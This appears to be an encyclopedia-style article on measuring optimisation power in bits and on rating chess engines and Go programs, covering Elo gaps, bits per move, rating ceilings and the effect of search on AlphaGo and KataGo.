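# Measuring the optimisation power of chess engines, Go programs, planners and trained agents

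## What optimisation power is and how bits measure it

Optimisation power measures how strongly a process steers events towards some outcomes rather than others. It is the improbability of getting a result at least as good as the actual one without any steering, and is usually stated in bits. Car parts shuffled at random will almost certainly not form a car that drives, and a player who makes random legal moves will almost certainly lose to a grandmaster, so building a working car or beating a grandmaster takes a lot of optimisation power.

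Writers on AI safety adopted the idea because it lets them discuss how powerful a system is without first agreeing on whether it thinks. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the measure in his blog post *Optimization* (2008), where he argued that a machine that steers the world into a terrible state does the same harm whether or not anyone considers it intelligent.

### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky's definition starts from everything that could have happened, the outcome space. It also needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worse to better but leaves open how much better any of them is. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative base-two logarithm:

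OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose eight outcomes are possible and a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a quarter, or 2 to the power −2, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one reached. Ties lower the score. If the goal is to get as many heads as possible from three coin tosses, three heads scores 3 bits but two heads scores only 1, because four of the eight possible results have at least two heads.

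The measure uses a logarithm because the raw fractions can be too small to write out conveniently. Yudkowsky pointed out in a later post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), that a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. Even improbabilities of that size are short numbers when expressed in bits. A chance of one in a million is 19.9 bits, according to the entry *Optimization* (2024) in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts both posts. Some authors use natural logarithms, which give nats. One nat is a chance of one in e, roughly 1 in 2.7, and equals about 1.44 bits.

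### Replacing the count with a baseline

A drawback of counting outcomes is that the score depends on how finely we divide the failures. If we describe the worst of the eight outcomes in more detail and split it into nine, there are sixteen outcomes in total. Two of them are still at least as good as the second best, so the score rises from 2 bits to 3, even though the process did the same thing.

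The cure is to weigh each outcome by how likely it would be without the process. That probability distribution is the baseline, and the definition becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline. However many pieces one splits a failure into, their probabilities add up to the same total. If all outcomes are equally likely, the formula gives the same answer as counting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several candidate formulas, adopts this form even for finite sets, and allows the baseline to stand either for what one expects if the agent does nothing or for what one expects if it takes some default action.

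Yudkowsky described the number as a measure of how surprised you would be by the result if you believed no optimiser was present. A high score is therefore evidence that there is one. But a commenter noted that if every plausible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one.

Many actions have uncertain results. The expected optimisation power of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability pₐ(x) that the action gives to each:

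OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) · OP(x)

With eight equally likely outcomes, an action that brings either the best or the worst on a coin toss has an expected score of 1.5 bits, while an action certain to bring the second best scores 2 bits. Picking one of the eight at random averages 1.09 bits, because some random picks turn out well, so a score of about one bit is unimpressive. As the number of ranked outcomes grows, the average for random picks rises towards one nat, or about 1.44 bits.

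An ordering carries no information about stakes, and the 2-bit action comes out ahead of the 1.5-bit action even where the second-best outcome is hardly better than the worst. For risky choices Yudkowsky turned to a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that also shows how much better it is than another. One can then work out the expected utility of every possible plan and find what fraction of plans would do at least as well as the chosen one. (Later attempts to write utilities straight into the formula for outcomes ran into trouble with arbitrary scales.)

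### Three choices behind every figure

No figure in bits exists until someone has settled the outcome space, the preference ordering and the baseline.

The choice of preference ordering matters because hindsight can supply one that makes any outcome look optimised. If someone tosses a coin thirty times and then ranks the resulting sequence above all others, the coin appears to have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to require predictions: a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens afterwards by more than the length of the claim itself. Otherwise, there is no gain in treating the thing as an optimiser.

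The choice of baseline can change the number just as much. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If people making no effort got a taco on one afternoon in eight in Berkeley and one in 1,024 in the desert (both figures are invented), the same taco would be worth 3 bits in Berkeley and 10 bits in the desert. The commenter thought that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem, which seems about right for anything messier than a board game.

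People also shift the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that a person judging a machine tends to give it no credit for obvious solutions, and so measures improbability from ordinary human competence instead of from random noise. A program that performs far above chance can therefore still look stupid to that person.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Information theory supplies three more quantities in the same units.

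Entropy is the average surprise of a random event. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so each side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and the coin's entropy is also 1 bit. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because most throws go as expected. Entropy does not depend on preferences, so a coin that always lands heads has zero entropy whether you wanted heads or tails. Optimisation power is the surprise of one particular event, getting a result at least as good as the one achieved, so it depends on which results are preferred.

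KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution q and an old one p it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x) ÷ p(x))

Let p be a fair die and q a loaded one that shows only fives and sixes, equally often. Each of those faces is three times as likely under q as under p, so the KL divergence of q from p is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For someone who wants high numbers, throwing a five also has an optimisation power of 1.58 bits. But a die that always shows a one has a divergence of 2.58 bits, and its optimisation power for the same person is zero. KL divergence measures how far behaviour has moved, whether towards better outcomes or worse ones. It also depends on the order of the distributions: the divergence of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten from a fair coin is 0.53 bits, while that of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.74 bits.

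Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If someone rolls a fair die and tells you only whether the number is even, your uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits (six possible numbers) to 1.58 bits (three), so the message carries 1 bit about the roll. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy left once Y is known. The results of two independent coin tosses have zero mutual information. Work on agents usually measures the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Empowerment, for example, is the largest amount of information an agent's actions could carry about later states. A high value means that the actions make a difference, whether good or bad, just as someone who always says "even" for odd numbers and "odd" for even ones still conveys a full bit about the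 die.

Some theorists use "power" to mean a parameter they set rather than a quantity they measure. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a baseline distribution, a value for each outcome and a number k, called its "optimizing power", and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the rule returns the baseline unchanged. As k rises, the expected value never falls, and as k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on outcomes with values near the highest possible. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by exp(k × value), then rescales the results so they sum to one.

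A fair coin shows how k relates to bits, with heads assigned the value 1 and tails 0. At k = 1, the Boltzmann rule makes heads come up 73% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.16 bits from the baseline. At k = 10, heads is almost certain and the divergence is just under 1 bit, which it cannot exceed however large k gets. The same k can mean different things for different optimisers, because the definition of Cross and colleagues also allows a rule that always picks a best outcome at any k above zero.

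### Power and effort

Optimisation power describes the result, and its formula does not include the effort used to reach it. Optimisation effort is the amount of samples, computation, time or money used. Suppose someone hides a number between 1 and 1,024. A player who guesses at random, without keeping track of earlier guesses, needs 1,024 guesses on average. A player who may ask whether the number is above some value needs ten questions. Both players achieve 10 bits of optimisation power. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of random guesses but adds only one question, so 20 bits would take about a million guesses or 20 questions.

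A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* argued that if evaluations, time and resources are ignored, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. The post had already partly answered this by dividing optimisation power by the resources used and reserving the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation. By this measure, Yudkowsky called evolution stupid by human standards, because although it made the butterfly, which engineers could not, it used the time and material of a global ecosystem of millions of species. He also objected to rating an AI system by its memory and processing power, and quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent.

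### What Yudkowsky did not claim

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can measure optimisation exactly outside small and formal domains. His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. To score it, one would have to survey the ways of arranging those atoms and rank every arrangement as a vehicle. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he said that exact measurement is also impossible for the vast majority of real-world problems. He described the measure, like exact Bayesian updating, as an ideal that practical methods approximate.

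Yudkowsky used "intelligence" to mean efficient optimisation across domains, and did not directly equate it with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. He explained this to a reader who had asked what separates intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a great deal of optimisation power in chess and almost none anywhere else.

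Researchers have measured working systems in several units. Chess engines and Go programs have Elo ratings, in points that predict the expected score between two players. Bits can also measure a chess engine's moves, as well as planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions to solve a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi. For a language model trained on a reward, researchers usually report the KL divergence from the model it started as, often in nats. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, in bits or nats, measures how much better a supposed goal predicts the moves of a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses actions) than chance does, and has been applied in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Effective empowerment, also in bits or nats, is the information that a language-model agent's actual actions carry about later states. AI research agents are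 measured in money by the expenditure horizon, which is the budget up to which an agent improves a result at least as much as a human with the same sum.

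## Chess engines: rating gaps and bits per move

The strength of a chess program is relatively easy to measure, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and programs can play each other thousands of times. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s and engine testers later took up.

### What a rating gap means

An Elo rating means nothing by itself. Add 1,000 points to every player and no prediction changes, because the formula uses only the gap between two players:

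expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings should each average 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should score just under 76%, and one rated 400 points higher should score about 91%, which is ten times the opponent's score. This ratio of scores is the odds, and each further 400 points multiplies it by ten. Since ten is 2 to the power 3.32, 400 points are worth 3.32 bits of odds, and one bit is about 120 points.

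A rating gap gives the odds against one particular opponent. Converting a result into bits of optimisation also requires a baseline player facing the same opponent. Suppose the baseline plays random legal moves and the opponent is rated 1,000 points higher. The random mover's expected score is about 0.0032, so its chance of winning is at most that, and a win against this opponent counts as at least 8.3 bits. A club player and the best engine get the same number of bits for this win, whatever their own ratings, because chess has no result better than winning. To score more bits, the engine has to beat a stronger opponent or win many games in a row.

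The formula also assumes that scoring odds multiply. If A scores ten to one against B, and B scores ten to one against C, then A should score a hundred to one against C. Go programs provide a well-known exception.

Federations estimate ratings from results. As Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, they add up the scores that the formula predicts for a set of games, compare the total with the points the player scored, and raise or lower the rating accordingly. Federations choose the size of this adjustment, and the World Chess Federation makes it four times as large for young players and beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400.

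### From random moves to Stockfish

A program that picks legal moves at random sits near the bottom of the rating scale. Tom Murphy, a computer scientist who makes videos under the name Tom 7, entered one in a tournament of more than 50 algorithms, many of them deliberately strange, and it was rated 477. Critics think that is too high, because about a third of the entrants were worse than random and gave it easy wins. One chess player guessed that its rating in an ordinary pool would be nearer −300. Stockfish, the strongest engine in the world, was rated only 2708 in the same tournament, below many human grandmasters, so the whole scale may have been compressed.

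Gaps this wide are hard to measure. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, played a modern Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, overnight, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Rating lists had put Rebel, on the hardware of its day, 1,129 points behind, and at that distance the Elo formula predicts about one draw for the weaker side in 330 games. A clean sweep therefore shows that the gap is large but gives little indication of its size. Testers need a chain of intermediate opponents, each close enough in strength to the next to score some points against it.

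Human players provide such a chain in the middle of the ladder. A player rated 2200 counts as a master, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. By the time Regan wrote, 11 players had passed 2800, and Magnus Carlsen had set the record of 2882 in May 2014.

Above that, there are too few games against humans to tie engine ratings to the human scale. Regan estimated that the notable games between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions, over 40 years, number in the low hundreds, and games between engines do not provide the link. Engine testers therefore fix one program's rating and rate the others relative to it. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) sets Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, at 3905 and rates a development version from 25 October at 3914. Pohl labels these figures "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines that play far above any human have no realistic human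 rating.

The choice of rating pool can affect an engine's rating more than several years of engineering. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists the previous release, Stockfish 18, at 4093 points in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces on the back rank start in shuffled positions, and 3829 in Chess324, which uses a smaller set of shuffled positions. The difference is 264 points, while the Stockfish developers put the improvement from version 18 to version 19 at up to 44. On the Fischer Random list, another engine, Reckless, is eight points ahead of Stockfish 18, within the margin of error.

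Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, found an even larger difference. They trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and let it play on the website Lichess. Its rating was 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on Lichess.

A program's rating can also drift when its code does not change. The engine author Yves De Billoëz, replying to Banks (2025) in *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)*, noted that his unchanged program had been losing about five points every few months. He suspected that strong new engines at the top were taking points from everyone below.

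Stockfish's rating of 3905 and the random player's rating of 477 may each be reasonable in its own pool, but no chain of games connects the two pools. The difference between the ratings, 3,428 points or 28 bits of odds, therefore doesn't measure how much better Stockfish is than random play.

### What search and hardware buy

Ratings within one pool are a good measure of how much extra effort improves play. A chess engine scores positions with an evaluation function, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. It also searches ahead through moves and replies to find the line that gives it the best position against the opponent's best defence. Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

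A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a naive search would do 30 to 40 times as much work for each extra ply. Once an engine has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, and Regan calculates that shortcuts of this type can reduce that factor to about six. Searching unpromising moves less deeply reduces it to below two, at the risk of missing something.

Around 1980, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, played versions of it that searched to different depths against each other. According to Regan, Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 rating points per ply, and a follow-up with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond depth 7. In 1990 Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. But Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which was building the machine that became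 Deep Blue, projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies would give a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue's actual strength between the two forecasts.

Diogo Ferreira repeated the experiment in 2013 with the engine Houdini 1.5a, at depths from 6 to 20 plies and over 24,000 games. An extra ply added about 66 rating points, or roughly half a bit of odds, when measured against the 20-ply version.

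Another tester repeatedly doubled the number of positions that Houdini 3 searched per move. The engine gained 303 rating points going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions, 136 going from 128,000 to 256,000, and 79 going from 2 million to 4 million. The gain per doubling fell from 2.5 bits of odds to 0.7.

Hippke slowed down a modern engine to estimate how well it would have played on older computers. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 under 2020 tournament conditions. He estimated that it would still have been rated about 3000 on a 300 MHz home computer from 1997, the year the supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He thought it would have matched Kasparov even on a 100 MHz chip available in 1994. These estimates imply that home computers were fast enough for superhuman chess years before anyone had written the program.

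To separate hardware progress from algorithmic progress, Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one. Over that period, a good desktop processor became only eight times as fast, which raised the old version's rating by 189 points. That is 30% of the 631-point gap between the versions in the developers' own tests of one Stockfish against another, and 50% of the 379-point gap on a public list with many different engines. Better algorithms account for the rest. All of these games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, so the split may differ in slower games.

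Ruoss and colleagues removed search altogether. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, each combine a policy network, which suggests moves, with a value network, which evaluates positions. The table gives their ratings in one tournament.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both, with a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
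| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Even a short search added more than 400 points to the better of the two networks. How a program uses its time matters too. In the same tournament, Stockfish 16 was rated 2711 when it had 50 milliseconds to examine each legal move separately, and 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time is nearly the same in both cases, because a position has about 30 legal moves.

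### Bits in the moves

None of these figures is strictly a measure of optimisation power, because no one has defined a baseline of no optimisation. Counting moves makes that baseline explicit.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side. Suppose that in each position exactly one move preserves the best result still available. A player who picks legal moves at random will find all forty of them with probability (1/35)^40. The optimisation power of playing that line is

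40 × log₂ 35 = 205 bits

or a little over 5 bits per move. The outcome space is the set of possible sequences of the player's own moves, the preference ordering puts one sequence above the rest, and the baseline is random legal play.

The assumption of a single good move is extreme. If five of the 35 moves preserved the result each time, the figure would drop to 112 bits. The baseline is extreme as well. Almost anyone who has learned chess avoids giving away the queen for nothing, so let the baseline player choose at random among three sensible moves in each position, one of which is the right one. Then the same forty moves are worth only

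40 × log₂ 3 = 63 bits

Some 142 of the original 205 bits thus go on not making moves that a casual player would already reject.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, provides a figure for a much stronger baseline. (Chess960 is another name for Fischer Random, after its 960 starting positions.) He compared the best move in a position with the second best and modelled a player who can reliably notice a difference of about 10 centipawns, which he found to be roughly grandmaster level. If Δ is the difference in value between the two moves, the information needed to pick the better one is

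S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

For two equally good moves this is 1 bit. For a difference of 10 centipawns it is 0.45 bits, and for an obvious move it is close to zero. For each of the 960 positions, Barthelemy added up these amounts over each side's first ten moves. White needed 4.97 bits on average and Black 4.71.

That is about half a bit per move, compared with five when the baseline was random legal play. The formula measures optimisation power against a slightly noisy grandmaster choosing between two moves. Because it ignores all but the two best moves, it can never exceed one bit per move, so it will understate the difficulty of positions with many tempting options. But the total also rose with the time human players spent thinking, which is some evidence that it captures real difficulty.

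Ranking the legal moves at each turn and adding up the bits is not a reliable way to score a whole game, because a move's rank doesn't show how much damage it does, such as losing the queen. With 35 legal moves, the best scores 5.13 bits, the second best 4.13 and the tenth best 1.81. A program that moves at random averages 1.33 bits per move, so after forty moves it would have a total of 53 bits, even though it would almost certainly have lost.

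### How high could a rating go?

The count of 205 bits also yields a ceiling for the rating of perfect play. Nearly all experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side errs. A random mover who happens to find all forty drawing moves will then draw even against a perfect opponent and score half a point. Its expected score is at least

½ × (1/35)^40 = 8.6 × 10⁻⁶³

The random mover's chances are better than this if there is usually more than one drawing move, so the Elo formula gives a gap of at most about 24,800 points. (A forum estimate gives 24,520 because its author rounded the expected score to 5 × 10⁻⁶².) Converting from bits at 120 points each gives about the same gap, using 205 bits plus one because a draw is only half a win. With the random mover rated 477, perfect play could be rated no higher than about 25,300.

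If we start from the player who chooses among three sensible moves, the gap falls to about 7,750 points. Carlsen is surely better than that player, so adding the gap to his record rating of 2882 gives a ceiling of about 10,600.

Both ceilings depend on how long games last. Computers blunder less than people do, and about 4 million games between computers on one chess server averaged 64 moves. Assuming 64 moves per game instead of 40 raises the upper bound on the gap between random and perfect play to 39,600 points. The bound rises because a random mover has more chances to go wrong, so the increase is little evidence of how good perfect play would be.

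Two other estimates extend trends in the data. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the share of draws at different ratings and found that it reached 100% at about 5,240 points. Extending Ferreira's 66 points per ply from depth 20 to depth 80, by which time most games are over, gives about 6,900. Extending it to 128 plies, for longer games, gives about 10,000. But the gain from extra search had been shrinking for decades before Ferreira measured it, and there is no good reason to think it stops shrinking at depth 20.

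Another difficulty is that different players can all count as "perfect". Play is usually called perfect if it never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. In a drawn position, many moves may keep the draw, and a perfect player could choose any of them.

A perfect player that chose at random among the moves that hold the draw would open with a useless rook's pawn move as readily as with a good central move. It would drift into worse and worse positions until only a few moves still held the draw, and then it would find one of those every time. It would never lose a drawn game, but it might hardly ever beat a strong engine because it would put so little pressure on its opponent. In a pool of strong engines, its rating would end up only slightly above theirs. A second perfect player that let Stockfish choose among the drawing moves would be just as safe and would win more often. A third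 player that knew all its opponent's weaknesses might even make a losing move on purpose if it could be sure the opponent would not find the refutation. It could then score more points than either perfect player against Stockfish but fewer against a perfect player, and a single rating cannot express both results.

Endgames show how much the choice among theoretically equivalent moves can matter. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, in tables that occupy 140 terabytes, and Thompson had earlier done it for king and queen against king and rook. The side with the rook usually loses. The textbook advice was to keep the rook close to the king, but Thompson's table showed that the defender could hold out longer by moving the rook away and harassing from the side. In 1978, as Regan recounts, Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with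 the queen against a computer that used the table. Browne had 50 moves to capture the rook. He failed at the first attempt, so the computer got a draw by choosing the moves that delayed the loss longest, although every defence lost in theory. Browne then studied the ending at length and captured the rook on exactly the 50th move.

### Draws compress the gaps

Draws also limit the rating gap between two strong players. In January 2026 Ed Schröder, in *Diary STC rating list*, reported 27,000 games between a new Stockfish and other strong engines. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. Its 64% score gives a gap of about 100 points under the formula. It won 6.6 games for each one it lost, which would correspond to a gap of 327 points if draws were left out.

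Elo counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, so it treats a draw as evidence that the players are equal. But players who rarely make a decisive mistake will draw most of their games with each other, whatever the difference in skill. In *STC Rating List November 20, 2025*, which covers 243,600 fast games between engines, 64.5% were drawn. The share was 45.9% on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), which is much broader and includes many weaker programs.

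Stockfish's developers therefore also report the ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost. In each pair, two versions play the same opening twice, with colours reversed, and the version that does better over the two games wins the pair. Stockfish 16 was up to 50 points stronger than version 15 and won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. The rating gap is 0.4 bits of odds, and the ratio of pairs is 3.6 bits. The developers reported a gain of up to 46 points and four times as many pairs won as lost for Stockfish 18, and up to 44 points and more than three times as many for Stockfish 19. The three rating gains are similar, but the pair ratios suggest that Stockfish 16 beat its predecessor most decisively.

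Regan uses draws to argue for a much lower ceiling than 25,000. Suppose one of today's best engines can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. It may have to play a slightly inferior move at random now and then so that nobody can prepare a trap for it. If it draws one game in ten and loses the rest, it scores 5%, which means the perfect opponent is 512 points ahead under the formula. If it draws half of its games, the gap is 191 points. Stockfish 19 has 3905 points on Pohl's list, so its perfect opponent would be rated about 4,400 in the first case.

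Nobody knows the true fraction, but the rating depends on it only weakly, so this argument is more informative than those that begin from random moves. Even if the engine could draw just one game in a hundred, the perfect player would be at most about 920 points ahead. Regan thought the ceiling in chess might be close, and that it would be higher in Go, where games are longer and the difference between winning and losing is finer.

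### Rating players by their moves

The result of a single game is only a win, draw or loss against a particular opponent, but the game contains dozens of decisions. Regan's other approach is to have a strong engine evaluate these decisions and to infer from them how good the player is.

The engine first assigns a value to essentially every legal move in a position. A model then gives each move a probability that depends on how much worse it is than the best one. The usual model, known as softmax or the Boltzmann distribution, is

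pᵢ = p₁ × e^(−uᵢ/s)

where p₁ is the probability of the best move, pᵢ that of move i, and uᵢ the loss in centipawns from playing it. The number s is the player's sensitivity, the size of the difference that he or she notices. Its inverse, 1/s, is a rationality parameter. It corresponds to k in the Boltzmann optimiser, with random moves as the baseline. (Researchers fit the same kind of parameter to the behaviour of agents in gridworlds.)

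Softmax is standard in machine learning and in physics, but it did not fit chess. Regan's lecture notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, give the equation that he used from 2011 to 2019 instead:

pᵢ = p₁ raised to the power e^((uᵢ/s)^c)

The second parameter, c, stands for consistency. In softmax, an inferior move's probability is a fixed fraction of the best move's, while in Regan's equation it is the best move's probability raised to a power, so the penalty depends on how many good alternatives there are. Suppose a move is worse than the best by exactly s. If the best move has a probability of 60%, softmax gives the worse one 22% and Regan's equation gives it 25%. If there are several good moves and the best has only 20%, softmax gives the worse one 7% and Regan's equation gives it little more than 1%.

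To turn the parameters into a rating, Regan trained the model on thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700. For a new set of moves, the model produces an Intrinsic Performance Rating with error bars. The analysis excludes the first eight moves of each game, which may come from memorised openings, as well as repeated positions and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

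This method can rate the quality of play separately from the result. In 1996 Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, scoring two points out of six. Regan's method rates its moves in that match at 2915, give or take 200, and Kasparov's at 2610, give or take 235. In the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won, the figures were 2850 and 2585. By this measure Deep Blue played more accurately in the match it lost, although the error bars are far too wide to be sure. The method can also compare players who never met, because it rates all their moves by the same standard. Pocket Fritz, a program on a mobile phone, won a tournament in 2009 with moves that Regan rates at 2905, about the same as Deep Blue's.

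The error bars are wide because a short match has few moves to analyse. Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov had about 200 usable moves. The two games that its predecessor, Deep Thought, lost to him in 1989 had 53, and the uncertainty was 815 points either way.

Regan acknowledges that the rating really measures similarity to Rybka 3, the 2008 engine used to evaluate moves in these analyses. It probably loses resolution before 3100, so it cannot rank today's engines, whose best moves Rybka might well mark as errors. It also measures a player's accuracy more than the problems the player sets for the opponent, so someone who steers the game into positions where other people go wrong will get better results than the rating suggests. The perfect player who chooses at random among drawing moves could also be rated too low, because Rybka would score many of those moves as poor.

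The early model also did not account for players' preference between moves that Rybka rated exactly equal and best. They chose the one it listed first 58% of the time. The second move had usually looked worse at shallower search depths, and people presumably see the shallow features first. Regan now uses the values from shallow search to predict a player's move, and the values from deep search only to judge it. According to the University at Buffalo notes, the newer model gives an inferior move the highest probability in 10 to 20% of positions. It treats weaker players as more easily distracted by attractive moves, rather than as people who prefer bad ones.

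Regan found the same sharpness of judgement in game results. He had Stockfish evaluate positions from human games and plotted the evaluations against the points the players went on to score. The curve had the same S shape as the Elo formula. It was about 60% steeper for players rated above 2600 than for players in the 1600s, so the stronger players scored more from a one-pawn advantage.

However, the steepness depends on the engine's units. If a program valued the queen at 15 pawns instead of 9 and scaled all its other values to match, it would choose the same moves, but the fitted steepness would fall by two fifths. A rationality parameter in chess is measured per centipawn, so it can be compared between players only if the same engine, or one with the same scale, evaluated all their moves.

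## Go programs: high ratings and an opponent that defeats them

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player who fills every empty point next to a group of enemy stones captures the group, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White usually gets a few extra points for moving second, including a half point that practically eliminates draws. Draws therefore don't compress Go ratings as they do chess ratings. But Go ratings fail in another way, because a program that loses to amateurs can beat one rated far above any professional.

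### The AlphaGo ratings

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, and rated it in a tournament against earlier versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move.

| Program | Background | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | 3,144 |
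| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learned only from games against itself | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Plays the move it gives the highest probability | 3,055 |

More hardware does not explain the rise. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's TPU chips, while Master and Zero each ran on four.

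Among the programs, the ratings predicted results well. Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies an expected score of 87%, and Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with two hours per player.

The connection to human players is weaker. Ratings computed only from games between AlphaGo versions are unrealistically high, an effect that Silver and colleagues call self-play bias. To link the scale to humans, they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation. The ratings of Master and Zero therefore depend on a few games against humans at the low end of the scale and on games between programs above that.

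### What search adds to a trained network

The last two rows of the table use the same neural network, which ranks moves and evaluates positions, as AlphaZero's networks do in chess. Without search, the program plays the move the network ranks highest. With search, it first runs many simulations, each following a line of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves that have done well so far, or that the network ranks highly but the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move along the way. After the simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most.

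Search raised the rating from 3,055 to 5,185, a gain of 2,130 points, or 17.7 bits of odds. Training alone had produced a network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion. Without looking ahead, that network should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

Subtracting the ratings doesn't cleanly separate the network's contribution from the search's, because much of what the network learned came from earlier searches. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search chose. The search also depends on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The 2,130 points measure what five seconds of search add to this network, and a worse network might gain more or less.

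### Ratings beyond the reach of human opponents

KataGo, an open-source program by the computer scientist David Wu, uses a similar method. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates its strength on the scale of a website that rates professional players. Without search, the strongest KataGo network of the time rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight simulations per move raised the rating to 3,063, and 512 simulations raised it to 4,500. The best human was rated 3,845. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 655 points means the human would win about one game in 45.

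No human had played KataGo often enough to check this. The estimate starts from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of games against the world's best player, although a 20–0 record is also consistent with a true win rate of 84%. They then added up rating gaps between ELF OpenGo and several versions of KataGo. Every step after the first compares one program with another, and the total is meaningful only if the odds of winning multiply from one step to the next.

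### How rating grows with computation

By the same estimates, KataGo gained about 240 rating points, or 2 bits of odds, each time the amount of search doubled between eight and 512 simulations. Wang and colleagues found that rating rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of search, for both weak and strong networks.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) also measured the effect of training. Jones chose Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, because its board size is easy to vary. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots and played them against each other in about 700 million games. The program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on these boards, an advantage over chess and Go, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each network was.

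Each network began at the level of random play, improved steadily and then levelled off, in the best cases at perfect play. During the steady improvement, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points. Doubling the computation therefore adds 150 points, or 1.25 bits, and a player should win about 70% of games against one with half its computation. (Jones rounds this to two thirds.) The minimum computation for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size.

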